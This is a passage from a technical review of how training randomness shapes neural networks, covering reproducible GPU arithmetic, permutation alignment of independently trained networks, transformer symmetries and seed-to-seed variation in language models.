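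Branching experiments with fresh noise gave the opposite order, with VGG-16 becoming stable at iteration 1,000 and ResNet-20 at 2,000. The ResNet-20 results are compatible because the network can stop magnifying a single tiny change by iteration 500 and still be unstable to fresh noise, which pushes it at every step, until iteration 2,000. The drop that Kwok and colleagues saw by step 125 also falls within the range of 100 to 500, although their network and training recipe were different.

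The VGG-16 result is harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues find that one change of 10⁻⁷ to the weights leaves a barrier if made before iteration 2,500. Fresh noise from iteration 1,000 onwards disturbs the weights far more, so a network that withstands the noise should also withstand the tiny change.

The training recipes are unlikely to be the reason, since both studies start at a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it tenfold about halfway and three quarters of the way through roughly 160 epochs. The measurements differ more. Frankle and colleagues measured test error at the end of training, with their 2-point allowance, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured test loss during training. Two networks can have a loss barrier between them but almost no error barrier, and a barrier partway through training may disappear by the end. The figure of 2,500 also depends on both when one copy is changed and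 when the copies are compared, so part of it may be the time the copies need to separate.

The order of the two networks is not strong evidence about which architecture settles first until someone runs both kinds of disturbance on the same VGG-16 and measures the same barrier at the end. Kwok and colleagues made that comparison on ResNet-20, where the single change gave the lower barrier, as expected.

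Zhou and colleagues found that the neural tangent kernel stays within a narrow range of directions after the turning point, which they call the "cone effect". The difference between two snapshots of the kernel stayed under the same ceiling for every time gap they tried, whereas steady drift in one direction would have made the difference grow with the gap. The cone effect is compatible with a stable late phase, but no derivation yet connects a confined kernel to the absence of a barrier.

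### What it takes to repeat a run exactly

If a change to one weight can redirect a run, two runs with the same seeds can end as different networks because one sum was rounded differently. Repeating a run exactly requires every operation to return the same bits. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of difficulty: running the same setup again, spreading the same training over a different number of GPUs, and moving it to GPUs from another manufacturer.

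Even on the same setup, fixing the seeds does not control the order of additions when numbers are added as they arrive, or the choice of algorithm when software picks one by timing the options. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its GPUs, lists both among the things to switch off, along with the automatic compilation of faster code and any choice of method for combining results across GPUs. Users must also keep the same library versions and number of GPUs. AMD recommends these settings for debugging and validation, not for production runs.

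The switches do not remove every difference between runs. When AMD trained a small version of the language model DeepSeek-V4 with its deterministic mode on, two pieces of custom code in the gradient calculation still made repeated runs differ.

Changing the number of GPUs changes how the computer divides each long sum, and so how it rounds. Rhyner and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion weights on four GPUs instead of two and found that some of its predictions changed before any training. In a 4-bit number format, which saves memory and time, 18 times as many predictions changed as in the usual 16-bit format. The data order can also change, because standard software assigns batches according to the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by fixing the order of text segments for the whole run. With R GPUs, segment m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m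 divided by R, so changing R changes which GPU loads a segment but not which segments a training step uses.

Reproducing a training run exactly is hardest on another manufacturer's hardware. Machines differ in whether they round once or twice when computing a × b + c. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Donaghy and colleagues made every machine round the same way and replace extremely small numbers with zero. They also computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so that every machine drew the same numbers.

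Fixing the order of additions can't remove every difference. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that the circuits NVIDIA GPUs use for matrix multiplication keep intermediate results in hardware-specific formats. Rhyner and colleagues therefore developed CertiSum, which makes the order irrelevant. In their 4-bit format, every product in a sum is a whole-number multiple of a common unit. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold any whole number up to 2²⁴ without rounding. If the products' absolute values, measured in that unit, add up to less than 2²⁴, no partial sum needs rounding and every order gives the same result. In their test, 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs met this condition. CertiSum checks the condition during training with little computation and uses a slower exact method for the remaining sums. Two hundred training steps gave bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs.

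Rhyner and colleagues also collected the costs that earlier systems had reported:

| System | What can change between the runs | Reported extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library | nothing | 2% |
| EasyScale | the number of GPUs | under 1% |
| EasyScale | the type of GPU | 236%, on image networks |
| CertiSum | the number of GPUs and the manufacturer | 12 to 61% |
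| Open-1B, from Donaghy and colleagues | the manufacturer, including ordinary processors | 420 to 580% |

The systems use different baselines, so the figures give only a rough ranking. CertiSum's overhead is measured against 4-bit training without the guarantee, and it reaches 77% for smaller inputs. Open-1B's is measured against fast 16-bit training in PyTorch. To limit the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained in 8-bit arithmetic. After 400 billion tokens, the loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit run on the same data. They also trained on about a tenth of the text used to train a comparable open model.

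Fixing the order of operations slows programs on NVIDIA GPUs less than it used to. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that a fixed order previously reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. By changing how a compiler arranges data in memory, they brought 19 of 27 test programs to within 10% of their speed without a fixed order. They also describe how DeepSeek made training deterministic for its V4 model, partly by replacing NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library with its own.

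Repeating a training run exactly has practical benefits. *OpGuard*, a system from the University of Michigan and the company ByteDance, compares two runs operation by operation and reports the first point at which their bits differ. It has diagnosed more than twenty faults in ByteDance's training runs, cutting the time to find them from days to minutes. Exact repetition also lets an outsider check that a published model came from the data and code its makers describe, which is the purpose of Open-1B. Running several seeds is still necessary, because repeating one run doesn't show how typical it is.

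The branching results suggest that reruns which only need to reach the same basin don't require exact arithmetic throughout training. Once a network is stable to SGD noise, rounding differences should not move it to another basin, because their effect is much smaller than that of a new data order. Exact arithmetic would then matter only up to that point, which for ResNet-20 is the first 3% of training. At the 15% slowdown that Summers and Dinneen measured, this would lengthen the whole run by less than half a percent. Saving a checkpoint at that point and starting every rerun from it would avoid even that slowdown. The reruns would still classify some images differently.

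## Whether networks from different runs are reordered copies of each other

A tiny change in the first steps of training can send a network to a different basin, but the two basins may hold the same function with the neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves the network to another point in weight space without changing the function it computes. If the basins differ only in this way, early randomness affects only how the neurons are numbered. Several groups have tested this with permutation alignment. They reorder the neurons of one trained network to match those of another, then measure the loss barrier between the two networks again.

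### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input x and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs:

f(x) = max(0, w1·x) + max(0, w2·x)

With w1 = 1 and w2 = −1, the network computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons moves the weights to a different point but leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the two versions destroys it:

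| Network | w1 | w2 | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mixture with a share a of the original network outputs |2a − 1| times the correct value, so the output falls to zero at the midpoint and then recovers. The two networks therefore have a loss barrier between them even though they compute the same function.

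A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders. For a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, the number of orders has about 3,500 digits, and for ResNet-50 it has more than 55,000. All orders are equally likely under random initialization, because shuffling the neurons at the start of a run gives the same trained network with its neurons shuffled in the same way. Two independent runs will almost never end up with the same order, so a loss barrier between them is not evidence that they learned different functions.

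### The one-basin conjecture

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) made a conjecture about networks above some minimum width (the number of neurons per layer). Informally, it says that one can reorder the neurons of most such networks that SGD finds so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They called the conjecture bold and set out to refute it.

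"The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks" proves a version of this claim for untrained, randomly initialized networks with one hidden layer. Suppose two such networks each have h hidden neurons and d input numbers. After some reordering of one network's neurons, mixing the two networks' weights gives a network whose output is within about h^(−1/(2d+4)) of the same mixture of their outputs, leaving out constants and logarithms. This bound approaches zero as h grows, but extremely slowly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the exponent is −1/1572, and halving the bound would take a network 2^1572 times as wide. The theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee for networks that classify images.

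Checking every order is also infeasible, since a single hidden layer of sixteen neurons already has about 2 × 10^13 orders. Entezari and colleagues therefore ran an indirect test on more than 3,000 trained networks. They took one trained network, shuffled its neurons at random many times, and compared the barriers between the shuffled versions with the barriers between independently trained networks. The two sets of barriers rose and fell together as the width, depth and data changed.

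Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, point out that this result would also appear if the conjecture were false. Shuffled copies of one network have barriers between them, and so might networks that compute different functions. The objection is strongest for deep networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the barrier between independent runs was about 90 points of training error, the maximum for a ten-class task. Barriers that both reach the maximum will match whether or not the conjecture is true.

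### Searching for the right order

Ainsworth and colleagues tried to find the reordering. Their main method, weight matching, searches for the order of network B's neurons that brings its weights closest to network A's. Reordering does not change the overall size of the weights, so the closest order is also the one with the largest dot product between the two sets of weights.

For a single hidden layer, the method scores each neuron of A against each neuron of B by multiplying every incoming and outgoing weight of one by the corresponding weight of the other and adding the products. It then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, a standard problem that fast algorithms solve exactly. In the two-neuron example, where all outgoing weights are 1, two neurons that both have incoming weight 1 score 2, while a neuron with incoming weight 1 and one with −1 score 0. Pairing the neurons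 in their listed order gives a total of 0 and the swapped pairing gives 4, so the method picks the swapped pairing, which undoes the reordering.

Deeper networks are harder to match because one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, so the best order for each layer depends on the others. With more than two weight layers, no fast exact method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Ainsworth and colleagues fix the order of every layer but one, find the best order for that one, then move to another layer and repeat until nothing changes. The search took 33 seconds for a ResNet-50. In the handful of cases where they shuffled a network to test the method, it recovered the exact shuffle within three or four passes.

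They tested two other methods. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data. The second method learns the reordering by gradient descent on the loss of the network halfway between A and B. It gave the lowest barriers but took by far the most computation.

### Where alignment worked

All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Weight matching also removed it between two ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initializations, but only when the networks were very wide. This was the first such result for a ResNet. At 32 times the usual width, ResNet-20 has roughly 280 million weights instead of 274,000. At the usual width, a barrier remained for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16. *BUMP* (2026) also reports large barriers after alignment for ResNet-20 at one and two times the usual width. For standard ResNet-50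 networks on ImageNet, alignment cut the barrier by 67%.

Ainsworth and colleagues also report that alignment failed early in training, for VGG networks on MNIST, and for ConvNeXt, whose design allows few of its neurons to be reordered. It failed for simple MNIST networks too if the learning rate was too low with SGD or too high with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. These failures don't refute the conjecture, because some untried order might still work. Ainsworth and colleagues consider it practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

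Width is also central in theoretical work. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied networks with one hidden layer trained to imitate another network. They found that as width increases, the loss barrier left after reordering falls, rises and falls again (double descent).

The type of normalization, which keeps neurons' activity within a steady range, also matters. The successful ResNets used layer normalization, while standard ones use batch normalization, which relies on averages stored during training. *REPAIR* (2022) traces much of the remaining barrier to a side effect of averaging. If two matched neurons vary equally strongly across images and have a correlation of c, the variance of their average is (1 + c)/2 times the original, or 70% if c is 0.4. This reduction accumulates from layer to layer, until neurons deep in the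 averaged network give nearly the same output for every image. Rescaling the activity to its original range, or recomputing the stored averages, lowers the barrier, so part of the apparent mismatch between two networks comes from the averaging. But the rescaled network is no longer a plain average of the weights, so a zero barrier after rescaling is a slightly weaker result than one without it.

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two networks by hand for which no reordering removes the barrier. Each has two hidden layers of two neurons and correctly recognizes all points with x1 below zero and x2 above zero. One network tests x2 in its first layer and x1 in its second, and the other tests them in the opposite order. All four possible reorderings leave a barrier because they move neurons only within a layer. The example does not contradict the conjecture, which concerns only networks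 that SGD finds, but it shows that any single basin must result from training and not from the network's design alone.

### Three versions of the claim

Aligning two networks does not establish that all trained networks share a basin. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, separate three claims:

| Claim | What it requires | Evidence |
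|---|---|---|
| Weak | For each pair of networks, some reordering removes the barrier. Each pair may need a different one. | Good for wide networks |
| Simultaneous weak | One reordering removes the barrier between two runs at every step of training. | Partial, for the networks they tested |
| Strong | Each network has one fixed order, and with these orders no pair has a barrier. | Slight, and only a trend with width |

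The weak and strong claims differ once there are three networks. Under the weak claim, network B may need one order to connect to A and another to connect to C, so the three may never fit into one basin. Only the strong claim matches the picture of a single basin and would let an engineer average many independent networks at once. The formal conjecture by Entezari and colleagues is even stronger, because it requires a single reordering of a network that connects it to every other network, with the others left in their original order.

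To test the strong claim, Sharma and colleagues trained networks A, B and C, aligned A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider, but it stayed much higher than when they aligned A directly to B. They suggest that better search methods or much wider networks might remove this difference. So far, the experiments support the weak claim.

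The simultaneous claim is the most relevant to timing. Sharma and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks with layer normalization on CIFAR-10, found the reordering from the finished networks, and applied it to their earlier checkpoints. The reordering cut the error barrier to between 3 and 8 points throughout training, compared with around 70 points between the finished networks without reordering. Most of these checkpoints would still not count as linearly connected under the 2-point limit of Frankle and colleagues. A low barrier in the first steps is also weak evidence that the networks match, because both are still close to guessing and mixing them can hardly make them worse.

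Weight matching on the checkpoints themselves failed until about epoch 80 of 150, though the neuron order from the end of training worked on the same checkpoints. The correspondence between neurons therefore exists long before weight matching can find it. The paper attributes the failure to the method's reliance on large weights, which appear late in training.

They also combined alignment with a branching experiment. They branched copies off each of two runs, trained them with new data orders, and applied the reordering they had found for the original pair. Copies of the same network became linearly connected if they branched after about five epochs. From that point on, the reordering also aligned copies from one run with copies from the other, although it had not been fitted to them. So one reordering can map one whole basin onto another from about the time the basin is determined.

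Matched neurons also seem to have similar functions. Pruning produces a mask, a list of the weights to keep. Sharma and colleagues took the mask from one network and applied it to an independently trained network after aligning the two. When retrained from an early checkpoint, the second network matched the accuracy of the full network with as little as 7% of its weights. Without alignment, the mask failed at every level of pruning.

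### Transformers have more symmetries

Transformers have symmetries other than reordering. Each layer of a transformer reads a list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its result to that list. Many transformers normalize the stream by dividing by its length. Rotating the stream doesn't change its length, just as turning the point (3, 4) to (5, 0) keeps it at distance 5 from the origin. The network's answers therefore stay the same if every layer's weights undo the rotation when reading and apply it when writing. Because the rotation can be by any angle, there are infinitely many equivalent networks, but only a finite number of reorderings.

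Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, aligned transformers by rotating the residual stream and reordering the neurons and attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the input. They started from weight matching, then trained the transformations to lower the loss of mixtures of the two networks near the midpoint. They used small vision transformers and two six-layer GPT-2-style language models trained on a collection of books. The table gives the barrier in test loss.

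| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with a rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, only reordering the stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Without alignment, the worst mixture of the two language models assigns the correct next token, on geometric average, about 1% of the probability that the original models do. The best alignment raises this to about two thirds, but the models are still not linearly connected. Comparing the last two rows shows that the barrier depends on which symmetries the researchers allow, so a barrier that remains after reordering may reflect a symmetry they left out.

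The trained rotation differed only slightly from the one found by weight matching, and the reorderings hardly changed. Theus and colleagues conclude that better rotations, found from the weights alone, might close most of the gap.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out which changes to an attention head leave its function intact, and their results suggest that the right set of symmetries varies between transformers. A head compares two positions by multiplying two weight matrices, and in the original design one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them without changing the result. Many current language models use rotary encoding, which places a rotation between the two matrices that depends on how far apart the positions are. The inserted matrix then cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation, which reduces its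 free parameters from 4,096 to 64 for a head of size 64. Tran and colleagues report that whether aligned transformers are linearly connected depends crucially on how they encode position. They also criticize Theus and colleagues for not aligning these matrices inside the heads, so 0.41 may not be the lowest barrier available for the small GPT-2 models.

### Aligned networks are not identical

A zero barrier after alignment shows that two networks fit in one basin, but networks in one basin can still compute different functions and disagree on many images. If two runs were exact reordered copies, alignment would make their weights equal, and moving from one towards the other would change nothing. In *BUMP*, however, moving a tenth of the way towards the aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average across 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the usual width. Moving the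 same way towards a random point had no effect, and moving towards the partner without alignment lowered accuracy slightly.

Ainsworth and colleagues found a similar sign that networks can differ by more than reordering when they trained two networks on separate, differently skewed parts of CIFAR-100. The average of the aligned networks had a lower test loss than either network, though not a higher accuracy, so each network had learned something that the other had not.

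Some pairs of trained networks cannot be reordered copies of each other. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, and compared the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along its separate directions. Reordering or rotating a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, but they differed visibly between the two optimizers. Models from the same optimizer had similar singular values, which is consistent with runs that differ only in their seed being reordered copies but doesn't prove it. Curved low-loss paths connected the models, even across optimizers, while straight lines between them crossed a large loss barrier.

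### When the runs share an initialization

Most of the networks in these alignment experiments started from different initial weights. Kwok and colleagues also aligned the copies from their own experiment, whose training differed only by one small change to the weights. If that change had only reordered the neurons, matching them should have removed the barrier, but they found that matching did not lower it at all.

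The copies may have learned different functions, or a better search might have found an order of the neurons that connects them. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge both explanations and favour the first. They reason that weight matching usually lowers the barrier between independently initialized networks at least somewhat, even when other methods do better. Its failure to do so for these closely related copies suggests that the difference between them is not one of order.

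Two features of the experiment weaken that argument. First, its ResNet-20 is only about twice the usual width, and *BUMP* found that large barriers survive alignment at that width even between independent runs. Second, weight matching picks the neuron order that brings the two networks' weights closest together. If each neuron's weights are still similar to their starting values at the end of training, that order will be near the original one, and matching will leave the barrier as it was even if a different order would have removed it.

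Closeness may be the wrong target for another reason. According to Kwok and colleagues, *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) found that matching generally does little to shorten the distance between two networks. As Theus and colleagues summarize it, the paper's explanation is that matching works by lining up the directions in which the two networks' weights act most strongly. An order that brings the weights slightly closer may fail to line up those directions.

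Evidence that doesn't depend on searching for a matching neuron order is more informative. Exact reordered copies would agree on every image, apart from rounding, but Summers and Dinneen's one-bit change produced as much disagreement as unrelated initializations do. Kwok and colleagues also measured differences in representation with angular CKA, which doesn't depend on neuron order. Weight matching easily recovers exact shuffles, so it too should have succeeded if the networks differed only in order.

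Early randomness therefore affects the function a network learns as well as the order of its neurons. This does not settle whether reordering the neurons could put the copies in one basin, because copies trained from a stable checkpoint share a basin and still differ in some predictions. For very wide networks, the alignment results suggest that basins differ mainly in the order of the neurons, and that the differences left after reordering resemble those within a single basin. No one has shown this for networks of ordinary width.

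A direct test would repeat the single-change experiment on a ResNet-20 with layer normalization at 32 times the usual width, where weight matching is known to connect independent runs. If matching still failed there, a weak search for the right reordering would no longer be a good explanation, and networks from the same initialization would be harder to align than independent runs. If it succeeded, the matching failure reported by Kwok and colleagues would most likely be due to width. The same test would be useful for fine-tuned language models that land in different basins, because they also start from shared weights.

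## What is known about language models

Most of the branching results so far come from small image classifiers trained on the same data many times. A language model usually trains on each text once, uses Adam or a closely related optimizer, and has far more weights. Kwok and colleagues found that their ResNet-20 was less stable with Adam than with SGD, so the figures for image classifiers may not apply to language models.

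Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is so expensive that researchers rarely repeat it. When they do, they usually compare whole runs with different seeds, which shows how much randomness matters overall but not when it matters. The few experiments that continue training one model in several ways are more informative about timing.

### Fifty runs at five sizes

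*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds training runs with new seeds to Pythia, a suite of open language models with one published run per size. It covers five of the smaller sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and adds nine runs at each, for a total of ten per size. Each run takes 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens, roughly one pass over the Pile, a 300-billion-token collection of English text. The seed sets both the initialization and the data order. The software shuffles documents before cutting the text into sequences, so the sequences themselves also differ between seeds.

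Runs of the same size developed alike in most respects. Van der Wal and colleagues described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five stages. The ten runs with 160 million weights entered the second stage at step 2,000, the third at about step 18,000, the fourth at about 61,000 and the last at about 100,000. The standard deviation of each transition time was 1,600 steps or less. The timing varied more among the runs with 410 million weights, even excluding the two that went wrong.

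Similar weight statistics do not place two runs in the same basin, because networks far apart in weight space can have weights of the same average size. Nor do the models give the same answers. To compare answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two finished models of the same size had a κ of about 0.5 on multiple-choice tests. If a test has four options and the models spread their choices evenly, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of the questions.

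Agreement between seeds was about 0.7 around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this was because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers. Agreement fell to 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. They also compared each run's answers with its own final answers. That agreement was about 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000, then climbed steadily.

After 7% of training, a model's answers predict its final answers about as well as the answers of a finished model from another seed do. Some of the later change is ordinary improvement that would happen without any noise. Still, the early part of the run doesn't determine which questions the model will get right, and this fits the gradual view better than a strict version of the early view.

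The release also contains six extra runs of the model with 160 million weights. Three change only the data order and three change only the initialization. Van der Wal and colleagues do not analyse these runs separately, so their paper does not compare the effects of data order and initialization.

### Steady loss and unsteady test scores

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varied the seeds for initialization and data order one at a time. Their hardware repeated calculations bit for bit, so nothing else could differ between runs. For each setting, they trained five models with 300 million weights, making 16 passes over 200 million tokens of web text.

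| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of validation loss |
|---|---|
| Initialization and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initialization only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources contributed independently, together they would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The measured 0.0082 agrees with Summers and Dinneen's finding in image classifiers that any one source produces nearly all the variation. But with five runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so independent contributions remain possible.

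The spread between runs is tiny compared with the loss of a single model of this size, which is about 3.6 by the law that Kim and colleagues fitted. The models' predictions differ far more than their losses do. Pooling the predictions of three models brought the loss below 3.43, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the spread. Varying only the initialization seed or only the data-order seed gave most of the benefit of pooling, and varying data order gave somewhat more. These runs do not test the golden path hypothesis, which concerns the noise level in a single pass through the data.

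A seemingly contrary report comes from Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*. He trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with eight seeds, and found that its test scores varied widely:

| Test | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predict the last word of a passage) | up to 4 points |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | up to 3 points |
| FDA (find facts in documents) | up to 9 points |
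| SWDE (find facts in documents) | up to 8 points |

Allen-Zhu still found large differences when he fixed the data order and varied only the initialization. He warns that a gain of 2 points, which researchers often treat as evidence that one network design is better than another, may be due to the seed.

The two reports have consistent findings on loss. Allen-Zhu found that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable, as were scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation. A standard deviation of 0.0082 in loss changes perplexity by only 0.8%. The reports differ on test scores, which average over far fewer items than the loss does. Kim and colleagues measured loss on about 4 million tokens, whereas a test may have only a thousand questions.

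The formula for independent mistakes, in which the variance of accuracy is D / 2n, gives a rough size for this effect. If exactly one of two runs is right on 30% of the questions in a 1,000-question test, the standard deviation of the score is 1.2 points. Among eight runs, the gap between the best and worst scores would typically be about 3.5 points, even though the runs are equally good.

Swings of 3 or 4 points may therefore be weak evidence of how good the seeds are. The swings of 8 or 9 points are harder to explain this way, since the test would have to contain only about 150 independent questions. Either some seeds are better at finding facts in documents, or a run tends to get many questions right or wrong together, for instance because they share a format that it handles badly.

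Scores also fluctuate within a single training run. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) compared models that had a short warm-up on artificial data with models that had none, at several checkpoints for each of 12 combinations of model size and training text. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the difference at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign from the average difference over the second half of training in six of the 12 combinations. In one of these, the warm-up seemed to raise the score by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but lower it by 0.3 points on average over the second half.

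An average over ten other tests was steadier, and its sign never flipped. So when two seeds differ on a single test, part of the difference may depend on when training happened to stop.

### One model continued on three sets of data

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) ran a branching experiment on a larger model in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a study of adding web addresses to training text. To estimate the noise in their results, they took an ordinary model with 1.6 billion weights at 90% of its 160-billion-token run and finished the training three times, each time on different text from the same source. In single-pass training, this amounts to three noise samples from one branch point.

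| Test | At the branch point | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.9 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 73.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.6 | 64.8 | 63.1 | 63.4 |
| HellaSwag | 66.6 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Average of ten tests | 55.0 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 55.6 |

The average score has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the standard deviations of the ten individual tests reach 0.9. If the tests' errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.16 points, which is close to the observed value. The average therefore varies less than the individual tests largely because their errors cancel.

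Gao and colleagues scored each test on 1,000 questions. By the formula for independent mistakes, spreads of this size mean that two copies differ on roughly 5% of the questions. This estimate is rough, but it is far below the share for two unrelated PolyPythias models, which would differ on about a third of the questions in the four-option example above.

Late noise therefore changes only a few answers. The law for late branching also predicts that copies separating after 90% of training differ by only a small part of the spread between unrelated models. The falling learning rate reduces the effect further. It follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak and is at about 12% by the branch point, so the noise in the last stretch is about an eighth as strong as at the peak.

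Gao and colleagues take the result as a sign that their experiments have low variance, and so run each one only once. The test is too lenient to justify this, because all three copies share their initialization and the first 90% of their training, where the noise was strongest. Separate runs should vary by at least 0.1 points. Their main result, a gain of 1.0 point from adding web addresses, is ten times that figure, and it is more convincing because it recurs with two other text collections and several model sizes.

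### Abilities that depend on the seed

A few runs end up clearly worse. In PolyPythias, two of the ten runs with 410 million weights, seeds 3 and 4, scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs whose training loss spiked suddenly, and their accuracy dropped sharply at the same time. The other eight ended with similar scores.

Both runs began to go wrong well before this was visible in their scores. They entered the third of the five stages too early, never reached the fourth in the usual way, and later fell back to an earlier one. Van der Wal and colleagues link the collapse to the singular values of the weight matrices, whose variance rose and then fell abruptly.

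They also tried to predict a run's final accuracy from the time it spent in each stage. For the models with 410 million weights, the fit explained 99% of the variation, and fits for most of the smaller sizes did nearly as well. With ten runs, two of them far from the rest, such a fit mostly separates the two failures from the eight successes. For the 160-million-weight models, which had no failures, the fit explained only 3%. Reliable predictions also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computing time by stopping a bad run.

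The cause of a failed run could be the initialization, the data order or a particular sequence of batches, since the seed changes all of them. Restarting the run from a checkpoint before its first spike, with a new data order, would show whether noise after that point caused the failure.

An ability may also appear at very different times in different training runs. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), who developed the method of sorting checkpoints into stages, trained a one-layer transformer with 40 different seeds to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such a network first memorizes its training examples and only later begins to answer new sums correctly, a delay known as grokking. Some runs reached that point thousands of epochs before others. If training had stopped at an epoch in between, some networks would have had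 the ability and others would not.

Hu and colleagues traced the delay to how much the overall size of the weights dropped just after memorization. It dropped by a moderate amount in the fastest runs, and by too little or too much in the slower ones. They also showed that the training recipe controls how much the seed matters. Changes that stabilize training, such as adding normalization layers, narrowed the delay and made the network less sensitive to its seed. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 went through the same stages in all 40 runs, but results varied between seeds once they removed features that make its training smooth.

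Allen-Zhu expects something similar in real language models. He argues that if the training text contains one-step and three-step reasoning problems but few two-step ones, a model may learn the hardest kind at an unpredictable moment, or only after very long training. He proposes this as an explanation but does not measure it across seeds. His own models read the birth years of three people, then three statements, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and had to give that other person's birth year. At this scale the models could only guess, so the task could not show whether learning the skill depends on the seed.

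Another explanation, which Kim and colleagues cite from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), applies to data in which any one of several features is enough to classify most examples. A single network tends to learn only one of these features, and independently trained networks learn different ones. This would explain why pooled models do so much better than single ones of nearly equal loss. It also suggests that networks trained from different seeds differ mainly in which of several equivalent features they use, and less in whether they have an ability.

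Language models seem to acquire basic skills at about the same point in training. In PolyPythias, models of every size began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Previous studies found that the mechanism language models use to copy earlier text forms at about 2.5 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues note that these early changes may occur too uniformly across seeds to reveal what causes them.

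### Fine-tuning from shared weights

Fine-tuned copies of a model all start from the same pretrained weights, so one might expect them to end in one basin, as copies that branch late in a training run do.

This expectation held for image models. According to Kwok and colleagues, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found that models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint generally withstand training noise and stay in the same basin. Juneja and colleagues (2023) then found that training noise alone could send copies of one pretrained language model into different basins, and that these basins generalized differently.

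The second result matters to anyone who chooses a fine-tuned model by its score on ordinary test data. Image classifiers in separate basins often have the same accuracy. If the basins correspond to different ways of solving the task, the difference may appear only on data unlike the training set. Jordan's fine-tuned BERT-large models differed in real accuracy from seed to seed even on ordinary test data.

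Kwok and colleagues could increase the size of the single change in their method until the copies separated, which let them find a threshold even for networks whose copies never separate under ordinary noise. They applied the method to fine-tuning in ResNets, vision transformers, BERT and OLMo, an open language model.

Pretrained networks tolerated changes orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialized networks did. But the threshold varied greatly between tasks. In some cases, a language model became less stable in fine-tuning after more pretraining, though this does not establish a general decline in stability.

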